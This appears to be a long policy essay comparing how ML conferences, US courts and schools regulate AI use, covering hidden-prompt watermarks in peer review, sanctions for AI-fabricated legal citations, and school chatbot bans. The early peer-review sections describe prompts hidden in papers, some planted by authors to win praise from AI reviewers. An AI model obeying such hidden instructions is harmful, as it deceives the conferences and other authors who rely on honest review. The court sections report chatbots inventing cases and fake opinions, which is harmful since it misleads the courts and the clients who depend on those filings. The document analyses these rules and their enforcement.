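The complaint about deception intensified when the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another large machine learning conference, also hid prompts in papers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover who was reviewing eight of the papers, said that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, replied that he had hardly seen such strong support for anything in conference reviewing. He said people were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI reviews without any effort.

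The hidden text affects only reviewers who give the paper to an AI, and it tempts nobody to do so, so calling it a trap seems a little unfair. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) suggests that a covert watermark might be the most ethical defence against AI reviews. It distinguishes this from the prompts that some authors hide in their own papers to win praise from AI reviewers. ICML forbids those prompts and can reject every paper by an author who tries to use one.

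Reviewers can't always tell the conference's hidden prompts from ones planted by authors. Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, and changed his mind only after finding another in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers have made the same mistake. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers never asked.

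The NeurIPS prompts may also have had a weaker statistical basis. The Transmitter reports that they asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write, and that another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her papers. ICML's guarantee depends on drawing rare combinations at random for each paper. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, a match would be much weaker evidence. The committee declined to discuss details, saying this would make the prompts less effective.

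A second objection is that ICML punished people who had broken no rule. ICML papers have more than three authors on average, so the 497 rejections probably affected over a thousand such people. The organisers' defence is reciprocity, since each paper receives nearly four reviews and its authors must provide one in return, from a reviewer they choose. The organisers had also published the risk beforehand. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the AI policy may have all their submissions rejected, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues told research group leaders in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that abuse by a co-author could get their papers rejected whether or not they knew about it. The actual penalty was milder, because ICML rejected only the papers for which the offender was the nominated reviewer. It is still harsh on a student whose supervisor nominated a careless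 colleague, and warning people about a penalty doesn't make it fair. But a penalty that fell only on the reviewer would be hard to design, because volunteers have little to lose besides their papers.

The organisers accept a third complaint, that the check ignores quality. They say they are not judging the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, only that the reviewers broke a promise. A thoughtful review that passed through a chatbot still breaks the rule, and the watermark cannot detect a lazy review written by hand, though ICML has separate penalties for low-quality reviews. The essay *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* describes the real problem as reviewers handing over their judgement without being accountable for it.

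Some authors, though, didn't want anyone to feed their unpublished work to an AI, and for them doing so is a harm even if the review is good. This defence of the ban covers roughly half of the 53,000 Policy A reviews. Authors insisted on Policy A for 7,041 papers, which at 3.8 reviews each comes to about 27,000 reviews. The other Policy A reviews were of papers whose authors had accepted some AI use.

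### ICLR's disclosure rule

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instead let authors and reviewers use AI for its 2026 meeting, but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the result. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR set out the penalties. A reviewer whose poor review contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Papers faced rejection for the same faults and for extensive undisclosed use of AI.

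ICLR used AI-text detectors only to choose which papers and reviews the area chairs should look at. The chairs had to find concrete evidence before anyone was punished, so a false positive took some of their time but did not harm the accused. Careful reviewers who disclosed their AI use were safe. The disclosure rule is weak because a reviewer who says nothing and makes no obvious mistake runs little risk. A rule about false claims also doesn't protect authors who don't want an AI to see their paper.

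ICLR (2026) later reported rejecting 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for procedural or content violations. That is twice ICML's share, but the two figures aren't comparable because ICLR's covers violations of all sorts, while ICML's 497 rejections were all for one offence by reviewers.

### What other conferences did

No single approach has won. Kim and colleagues surveyed the rules for reviewers at other venues, and the range among 2026 conferences is wide.

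| Conference in 2026 | What reviewers could do with AI |
|---|---|
| CVPR, ECCV, AISTATS | Nothing |
| CHI | Correct their language, without showing the paper to an AI |
| ICML | Nothing under Policy A; understand papers and polish text under Policy B |
| NeurIPS main track | Use the conference's own tool, on certain papers only |
| ICLR, COLM | Anything they disclosed and took responsibility for |

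NeurIPS (2026) planned an experiment in which every reviewer could use an AI tool built into the reviewing website for some papers and no AI for others. For each paper, reviewers would be randomly assigned to work unassisted, with an open-ended chatbot, or with a more structured one. An official tool keeps papers confidential and can record what reviewers ask it, but it can't stop them from opening another chatbot, so NeurIPS still wanted hidden prompts.

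For papers, as opposed to reviews, NeurIPS went back to a style detector, Pangram. It ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Of these, 273 (28.2%) got the maximum score, meaning Pangram found AI text in every part of the paper. Audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most one human-written paper among the 273. But that rate comes from tests on other people's writing and may not hold for these authors. The organisers can't use a watermark here because the authors supply the document.

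The hidden prompts will probably stop working. Some of ICML's surveyed reviewers already called them obsolete because people and newer models can avoid them. AI companies also have good security reasons to build models that ignore instructions hidden in documents. Many respondents wanted conferences to stop policing the tool and hold reviewers responsible for what they sign.

For its 2027 meeting, ICLR is asking reviewers to show how they wrote their reviews. They first file a report written without AI, which authors don't see. They may then polish the review with AI if they share everything they typed into it. A large mismatch between the first report and the final review counts as misrepresentation and can get all the reviewer's papers rejected. The rule for the first report is a small technology ban, and a reviewer could still have a chatbot write that report. But the reviewer would have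 to make a false statement to the conference, and the chairs would have two documents to compare instead of one.

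## Courts: bans on AI in filings and duties to check citations

ICML needed hidden watermarks to prove that a reviewer had used a chatbot. Courts need them less because an invented citation appears in the filing itself. US judges could also punish that error before there were rules about AI, and in 2023 a judge punished two New York lawyers for it.

### Mata v. Avianca and Rule 11

The two lawyers represented a man named Mata in an injury suit against the airline Avianca. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. They said their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. ChatGPT gave them at least six nonexistent decisions with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these cases, the two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also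 written.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. Charlotin notes in his database that Castel was punishing the lawyers' refusal to correct the record as well as the original mistake.

Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have since repeated the line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The phrase "existing law" comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims, and that evidence supports their factual claims.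 A judge can punish a breach, but only as heavily as needed to deter the signer and others from repeating it. If the other side asks for the penalty, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

Rule 11 is an accountability rule that includes a duty to check. It is decades older than ChatGPT and doesn't mention tools, so Castel could punish the lawyers without an AI rule. But it contains no warning about chatbots, and courts decide case by case what counts as a "reasonable inquiry." Someone who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a case might honestly believe that asking one was a reasonable inquiry. Judges who wanted to prevent the error as well as punish it therefore had some reason to write something more specific.

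### Three bans in Ohio

Three federal judges in Ohio chose to ban AI in filings. Michael Newman, in the Southern District, uses nearly the same wording as Boyko in the Northern District, including the exemptions for legal databases and ordinary search engines. Jonathan Greenberg, a magistrate judge in Boyko's court, has a template order that he can issue in individual cases.

Greenberg's template exists in two undated versions. One exempts Google and Bing, as the other two judges do. *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel* drops that exemption and extends the ban to search engines' AI Overviews. This stricter version is probably the later one, because it looks like a correction. It narrows the ban from "Artificial Intelligence" to generative AI, the kind that writes text, and covers a search feature that the other version does not mention.

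Under the looser version of the ban, a lawyer who copies an AI Overview into a brief can argue that the information came from Google. Under the stricter version, a person who types a legal question into Google will probably see an AI answer without asking for it, and may break the ban by relying on it.

Both versions exempt Westlaw and LexisNexis, which now sell generative AI tools. Vaquill examined the US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. The database names the AI tool in only 117 of them, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product sold to lawyers. In Farris, a 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's AI assistant, CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Ohio, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

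Greenberg could reply that he exempts only information "gathered from" the databases, so a brief that CoCounsel drafted would still break the ban. That reading is sensible, but it lets lawyers use a product to search but not to write, and neither the judge nor the other side can see which they did.

Newman's ban came up in Whaley v. Experian, a lawsuit against a credit reporting company. The plaintiff admitted using AI to prepare filings that cited nonexistent cases. Newman reminded both sides that they could not use AI for any purpose and listed the possible penalties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI* reprints the passage. He dismissed the lawsuit on its merits, not as a penalty for using AI.

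The invented cases presumably revealed that the plaintiff had used AI, and citing them already violated Rule 11. If he had checked each citation and removed the fakes, he would still have been violating Newman's ban, but probably nobody would have noticed. The ban may have discouraged other people from using AI at all, but in the one case where it visibly mattered, it only gave the judge a second reason to object to conduct that Rule 11 already prohibited.

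All three judges try to make detection more likely by requiring parties to tell the court at once if they discover AI use in any document in the case. But parties can't see how the other side's documents were written any better than the judge can, so they will mostly find errors. The duty also gives them an excuse to accuse an opponent who writes well, and who would struggle to prove that no AI was involved.

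The federal court for western North Carolina required lawyers to file a certificate with every brief stating that the brief was prepared without AI, according to a news summary in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The certificate works like ICLR's mandatory section on AI use, because a lawyer who hides AI use has to sign a false statement.

### Duties to check

Most of the other court rules let people use AI and make them check the result. They differ in how much paperwork they add.

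| Court | What filers must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three federal judges in Ohio | Use no AI, apart from exempt databases and, for some, search engines | Technology ban |
| Federal court, western North Carolina | Certify with each brief that AI did not help | Technology ban with a certificate |
| A fourth federal judge in Ohio | Declare which parts AI helped write and with which tool, and certify accuracy | Disclosure and verification |
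| A federal judge in Colorado | Certify in every filing whether AI was used, and check what it drafted | Disclosure and verification |
| Connecticut state courts | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Verification |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Certify that a person checked the cited authorities and quotations | Verification |
| Fifth Circuit | Nothing specific to AI | General accountability |

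James Graham, the fourth Ohio judge, sits in the same federal district as Newman. *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Graham, 2025) requires anyone who used AI to identify the AI-assisted content by page, section or paragraph, name the platform, and certify that they reviewed the source material. So a litigant in southern Ohio may have to describe their use of ChatGPT in detail or may face dismissal for using it, depending on which judge gets the case.

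Judge Starr's certificate in Texas let filers either avoid AI or have a person check its output. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, later proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Lawyers' opinions had been mixed, and some thought the proposal too weak.

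The Fifth Circuit has since punished invented citations without an AI rule. In February 2026, in Fletcher v. Experian, it ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order on AI after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

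The Tenth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had checked. In *Dodds v. Bridges* (February 2026), for example, the court rejected an appeal and warned the man who brought it about "what appears to be his misuse" of AI. The wording was tentative because the judges could see the faults in his brief but not how he wrote it.

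The 10th Circuit is the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt a rule specifically about AI. The court published the rule on 20 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawyers and self-represented people must certify that a person has verified the authorities and quotations they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they don't comply, the court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike the document, or decide the whole appeal against them. It can also fine them or make them pay some of the other side's legal costs.

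Some of these penalties affect the wrong person. If a lawyer fails to check a citation and the court treats the argument as abandoned, the client loses the argument. ICML had the same problem when it rejected papers because of one co-author's conduct. A fine is fairer to the client but has little effect on a self-represented person with no money, so a court that wants a rule to work on everyone has some reason to keep both fines and the power to treat arguments as abandoned.

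A certificate adds to Rule 11 by warning people, just before they file, that chatbots invent cases, which some of them don't know. It also spares the court an argument about whether an inquiry was reasonable, since a nonexistent case is strong evidence that the certificate was false. But careful lawyers have to file one too, and people can easily stop reading a form they sign every time. Comparing the Tenth Circuit with the other appeals courts after 2027 might show whether certificates help, if someone also counts the filings without errors.

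Connecticut's state judges introduced a similar duty in June 2026, with penalties that can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Their rule covers AI-produced evidence as well as citations.

There is little sign of a single national rule on AI in court filings. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) describes a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold AI-generated evidence to the reliability test that judges apply to expert witnesses. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that in autumn 2026 officials were moving toward shelving a project, probably this one, because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 would not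 have covered citations in briefs. But Greenberg met the same problem of definition with search engines, and a rule for every federal court would be much harder to correct than a template.

### The challenge to compelled disclosure

Nina Wang, the Colorado judge in the table, requires every filing in her court to include a certificate about "the use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everybody who helped draft the filing. If they used AI, they must also certify that a person reviewed the text it drafted and that the citations are real. In Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition, the plaintiff asked Wang to remove the reference to this order from his case. He argued that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing him to speak, and that it violated his rights to due process and equal protection. He also argued that it intruded on work product, the notes and drafts that the law lets a party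 keep private while preparing a case.

Wang rejected all of this in April 2026 as "without merit". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) explains why she was probably right about free speech. Courts already make lawyers state how many words a brief contains and who paid for certain outside briefs, and they restrict what lawyers may say at trial. Forcing every lawyer to include the Pledge of Allegiance might be unconstitutional because the pledge expresses a viewpoint, but a statement about AI use doesn't express one.

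The ruling binds only the parties in that case, but the free speech argument looks weak in any court. The work product objection seems more serious to a lawyer, especially under an order like Graham's, because marking each AI-assisted paragraph gives the other side some idea of how the lawyer prepared. Verification rules such as the Tenth Circuit's avoid this problem because the signer reports only that somebody checked.

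### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented legal material was a real problem. By late November 2026 it had reached 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers suggests that the problem grew fast.

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
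|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Although judges were fining lawyers throughout this period, the table doesn't show that fines are ineffective, because AI use also grew. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opponents also learned to look for fake cases, and Charlotin got better at finding the decisions through referrals and automated searches.

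An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs, 10% contain a fake case, and courts notice a tenth of those, or 10 briefs. Two years later lawyers file 20,000 such briefs, 2% contain a fake case, and courts notice half of those, or 200 briefs. The number of briefs caught has risen twentyfold, while the share containing a fake case has fallen by four fifths.

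The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and late November. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. He would need to find 86 more from the third quarter to cancel the decline since the first, which seems like a lot. The fourth quarter, though, is on course for only a little over 200.

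Neither the rise nor the decline shows whether sanctions work. Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of the problem, to which well-publicised fines probably contributed. But if software invents fewer cases, lawyers will file fewer of them even without fines. Judges may also mention the problem less as it becomes familiar, which could lower Charlotin's count because he includes only decisions that address AI use in more than a passing reference.

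Comparisons between countries are even weaker. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October, while Charlotin's database listed 1,492 in the United States. Charlotin says his US coverage is especially strong because American court information is easier to get.

### Who gets caught and what they pay

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases, or about 59%, and lawyers for 587. Nobody knows how many people in each group use AI, so these numbers don't show which group is more careless. Vaquill points out that the database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm either, so it can't be used to test the common idea that small firms cause most of the trouble. The idea is plausible, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to catch the mistake and may not pay for a full research service.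 Law360 describes a solo lawyer in Connecticut whom a federal judge fined $500 for a brief full of false citations, but a few such cases can't establish a pattern.

The people caught had mostly used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). This is hard to confirm in lawyers' cases, because the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US cases. Judges could deal with these cases without identifying the software, which a ban that exempts some products would have required them to do.

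Most penalties are modest. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases have a dollar figure above $1, and the median of those is $3,000. The largest is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. These figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's costs. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer had used inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings.

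Suppose again that a lawyer saves $300 worth of time by not looking up the cases. At the median penalty of $3,000, a one in ten chance of having to pay cancels out the saving. The lawyer also stands to lose more than the fine, because clients can read about it, and 116 of the 587 cases also involved a professional sanction.

Judges often base the penalty on what the lawyer did after someone discovered the fake cases. In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims they were supposed to support, which the judge called a coverup. In Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the west, ordered the lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It noted that lesser penalties might have been enough if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they asked to correct the filing. A Colorado lawyer was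 suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had found the problem before a hearing, told nobody, and then blamed an intern.

Lighter penalties for honesty seem a sensible way to treat people who didn't know the cases were fake, since they can still affect what those people do next. They work less well under a ban. If AI produced a wrong citation, a lawyer who reports it in Boyko's court also admits to breaking the ban, and so has a reason to blame something else.

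### What a ban costs people without lawyers

Hicks notes that many people who represent themselves turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Some legal scholars told Law360 that judges' orders might discourage these people from using it. The Ohio bans are especially hard on them because the judges exempt Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for their services. A lawyer with a subscription can therefore use a product that includes AI, but a tenant replying to a "motion to dismiss" can't ask a free chatbot what the term means.

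Greenberg's order also forbids "shadow counsel", meaning lawyers who help with a case without appearing in it or disclosing their help. He does this to keep Rule 11 meaningful, since a hidden author can't answer for a filing. A person who would have had a friend with a law degree tidy up a draft now has to persuade that friend to help openly, and can't use AI as a free substitute.

The penalties are also more severe for people who represent themselves. A lawyer who breaks the ban might pay a fine and carry on with other clients, but a self-represented litigant may have only one lawsuit, which the judge can dismiss.

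On the other side, self-represented people are the least able to judge a chatbot's legal advice, and bad advice can lead them to spend a year on a hopeless claim. Their opponents have to look up and answer the fake cases, and may not have a lawyer either. The Connecticut judge who imposed the $500 fine was concerned that the fake authorities could have misled an opponent without a lawyer.

A rule requiring people to check their citations addresses most of this with less burden than a ban. Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, runs a free tool called Citation Lookup that finds a case from its citation. Checking that a dozen cases exist might take half an hour. Reading them to see whether they support the argument takes much longer and is harder without legal training, so the rule is still harder on people without lawyers. But they can still use AI to understand a form, translate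 a letter or organise their evidence.

The project also lets people connect an AI assistant to its collection of court decisions, so that the assistant can look up real cases. This should prevent most invented citations, but a ban on AI in filings forbids this use too.

### Errors that a citation check misses

Citation rules are well suited to catching invented cases, an error that is becoming less common. Hicks lists errors that are harder to find, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support or relying on a decision that a higher court has set aside. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or conceded points unnecessarily.

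A lookup tool can find fake cases, but someone has to read a real case to see that a filing misuses it. Checking whether a case is still good law takes a citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated each decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client can notice a bad concession. The Tenth Circuit's original proposal would have required filers to confirm that a person had also checked the legal analysis. That would cover more of these errors, but a judge can't easily tell whether a weak argument came from AI, carelessness, or an honest difference of opinion.

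Checking for fake cases is getting cheap enough for courts to do themselves. Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A court could run this on each filing as it arrives. The software would sometimes flag a real case that is missing from the collection, but the filer could then produce it. Automated checks nearly eliminate the saving that Shavell attributes to investigating only after harm, and they let the court stop a fake case before the other side spends time on it.

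Neither kind of check reduces the number of filings. Graham gave volume, along with reliability and accuracy, as a reason for his order, and in September 2026 three Florida judges warned of a "flood of filings that are difficult to navigate" (Wilkins 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*). A ban could help in theory, because much of the volume depends on AI, but in practice it would reduce only the filings of people who obey it. It is also hard to establish how much of the increase AI causes, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* acknowledges. Courts could instead limit the length or number of filings, as curl limits pull requests, though they would have to be more careful than curl because people have a right to bring their cases.

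### A ban on chatbots during argument

A ban on AI is much easier to enforce when the judge can watch. On 12 November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in southern Illinois, held a hearing in an employment case against US Steel. Whenever she asked the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question, he typed on his phone, waited, and read out an answer. Some pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026). He first said he was writing notes into a "system" that pulled up his record of the case, but when she asked whether he was using AI, he admitted it. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

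Judge Rosenstengel wrote in an order on 30 November that Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent on" AI "to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She did not punish him, but she updated her guidelines to ban everyone from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial, a rule the court "previously thought went without saying". The ban also covers people representing themselves (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US judge bans use of AI in her courtroom*). Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

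The detection problem that undermines the Ohio bans hardly arises here. Rosenstengel saw the typing, heard the pauses and could ask about them on the spot. A small penalty is enough to deter lawyers if nearly every breach is detected. An innocent lawyer can dispel suspicion by showing the judge the phone.

The ban also fits the harm more closely. A brief can be good whoever drafted it, but a judge asks questions at a hearing partly to find out whether the lawyer has thought the case through. Rosenstengel saw no sign that Applewhite considered whether the answers were accurate or served his client. A rule requiring lawyers to understand their own arguments would express her purpose more directly, but she would have to judge understanding during the hearing, whereas a phone is easy to see. She still allows AI in preparing filings and holds the people who submit them responsible.

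Her rule does forbid some harmless uses. She distinguished what Applewhite did from using AI to search the record faster, but the wording forbids both. Read literally, it would also cover live AI captions for a lawyer who is hard of hearing. A judge in the room can easily make an exception for captions, but people who don't realise they are breaking Boyko's ban won't know to ask for one.

Rosenstengel also added a footnote addressed to AI systems. She asked them to warn users who seem to want legal analysis in the middle of a hearing that courts generally frown on this, and to suggest checking the local rules. Any effect depends on AI companies building this into their products, since a chatbot is otherwise unlikely to respond this way because of the ruling.

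The rule relies on the judge being able to see the lawyer, and this is the part most likely to weaken. At a video hearing, a lawyer can keep a chatbot on a second screen, off camera. Futurism has reported on a man caught getting advice through smart glasses during cross-examination. The rule allows a lawyer to have an AI write answers to the likely questions the night before and then memorise them.

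## Schools: chatbot bans and AI-text detectors

Teachers can easily watch students in class but not at home, where students do much of their graded writing. Schools have tried blocking chatbots on the equipment they control and using software to estimate whether AI wrote a finished essay.

### New York's first block

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked the chatbot on its devices and networks, for teachers as well as students. The department cited harm to students' learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. A spokeswoman told Government Technology that the block dated from December and that schools had asked for it. Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland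 soon did the same.

Chatbots have become much more accurate since 2023, which weakens the second reason. The first probably gets stronger as chatbots improve, because students can hand over more of their work to them.

New York City's education department put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites, alongside Netflix and Roblox. Such a filter blocks the listed sites on the school's network and on school laptops, but not on phones using mobile data or family computers at home, as ABC News' *New York City school officials block access to controversial artificial intelligence ChatGPT* pointed out at the time. Students could therefore use ChatGPT for homework essays much as before, unless their only computer came from the school.

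The city lifted the block that May. The schools chancellor, David Banks, explained the decision in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023). According to Education Week (2023), he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He encouraged schools to explore the tools. By August, Los Angeles was also considering looser rules.

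### Bans for younger children in 2026

Three years later both cities brought back restrictions. New York announced a one-year moratorium on 2 September 2026, and Los Angeles announced its own later the same day, surprising some of its officials (Mills Rodrigo 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Until then, Los Angeles students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after taking a course on responsible use (Merod 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Seattle's restrictions followed in November (Mills 2026, *Seattle Schools AI Ban Covers K-5 After Safety Concerns*). Norway had announced a national rule with age limits in June (Stan 2026, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*).

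| Place | Students covered | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade (about 14) | No software in which students use generative AI | September 2026, for one year |
| Los Angeles | All, about 378,000 | Generative AI blocked on district devices | September 2026, for one year |
| Seattle | All grades | Generative AI tools and Google's AI search summaries blocked | 9 November 2026 |
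| Norway | Ages 6 to 13 | Near-total ban; ages 14 to 16 need a teacher's supervision | Late August 2026 |

US states have mostly left the decision to school districts. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classrooms across 27 states, 11 of which had become law by 10 June. The enacted laws it describes require AI courses, guidance or local policies, and none bans AI by age. Oklahoma, for instance, requires every district to adopt a written policy and lets parents opt their children out of AI tools. One bill in New York, A.9190, would prohibit most classroom AI below ninth grade.

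Cheating is only a small part of the case for the new bans. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says that generative AI can get in the way of human interaction and hands-on learning in the younger grades. At a press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He compared AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use but a 16-year-old can learn to handle. Parents in New York and Los Angeles also worried about student data and well-being, according to Merod's *A summer of AI bans in schools* (2026). Norway's government acted after a broad decline in test scores, according to Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026).

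New York's new rule is easier to enforce than the 2023 block because it mainly restricts the schools' own software. The city decides what its schools buy, so it can switch off the AI features in a reading program or drop the program. The city said it was doing one or the other with more than 38 products. This gives parents who objected to children learning to read by talking to an AI tutor what they wanted, and no one has to police students.

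The rule has little effect outside school. When a reporter asked what the city would do about students who cheat with AI at home, Chancellor Kamar Samuels talked about supporting teachers and continuing conversations with parents. Asked whether students would be punished for using AI in class, Mamdani said he trusted principals and teachers to carry out the policy. Both answers are in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). New York's statewide ban on phones in schools closes one gap in the 2023 block, since students can no longer easily get around the filter by using a phone under the desk.

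Schools face the same problem of definition that troubled Judge Greenberg in Ohio. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that generative AI is now hard to separate from other software. It arranges slides in PowerPoint, reads text aloud, and sometimes predicts the next word of an email. Los Angeles told its students not to interact with Google's AI summaries, but students can't undo having read an answer. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She has a point, since a district can turn off chatbots and essay writers and tolerate some predictive text. But New York City had little hard data on how much AI its schools were using, and it had not yet published the list of affected products when it announced its policy, according to Chalkbeat's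 *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

New York exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, such as eye-tracking software, and an app that translates between teachers and families. These exceptions protect some of the students who would lose most from a ban, but there is none for students who have nobody at home to help with maths.

The city promises to judge the policy by its results, but this will be hard because the moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no similar city schools without it for comparison. ICML randomly assigned papers to its two AI policies, and a school system could similarly have started the ban in some schools a term earlier than in others. The planned evaluation covers the high school pilots.

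### What chatbots do to learning

The best-known evidence that chatbots can harm learning comes from a field experiment in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with nearly a thousand students in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic and students worked on practice problems with the help their group was allowed. The students then took an exam on the same material without notes, books or laptops.

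The first group practised with their textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the solution to each problem and advice about common mistakes.

The table sets the average mark of the group without AI at 100.

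| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam than students without AI. Many had asked it for the answer. The GPT Tutor group's exam marks did not differ significantly from those of students without AI.

The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, so a 14-year-old's feeling that a chatbot is helping is not good evidence that it is. This supports Schauer's defence of rules, which is strongest where people judge badly for themselves.

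GPT-4 got these problems right only about half the time, whereas a current model would solve nearly all of them. Students who copied its answers would do even better on the practice problems, but there is no reason to expect them to do better on the exam, since they would have even less need to work anything out themselves.

The GPT Tutor result favours regulating how students use AI over banning it. Both AI groups used the same model, and the harm mostly disappeared in the version that did not give out answers. A technology ban forbids both versions. But the result doesn't show that a ban harms students' learning, because the tutor group did no better in the exam than the group with textbooks. Showing that would require an AI tutor that improves on ordinary teaching.

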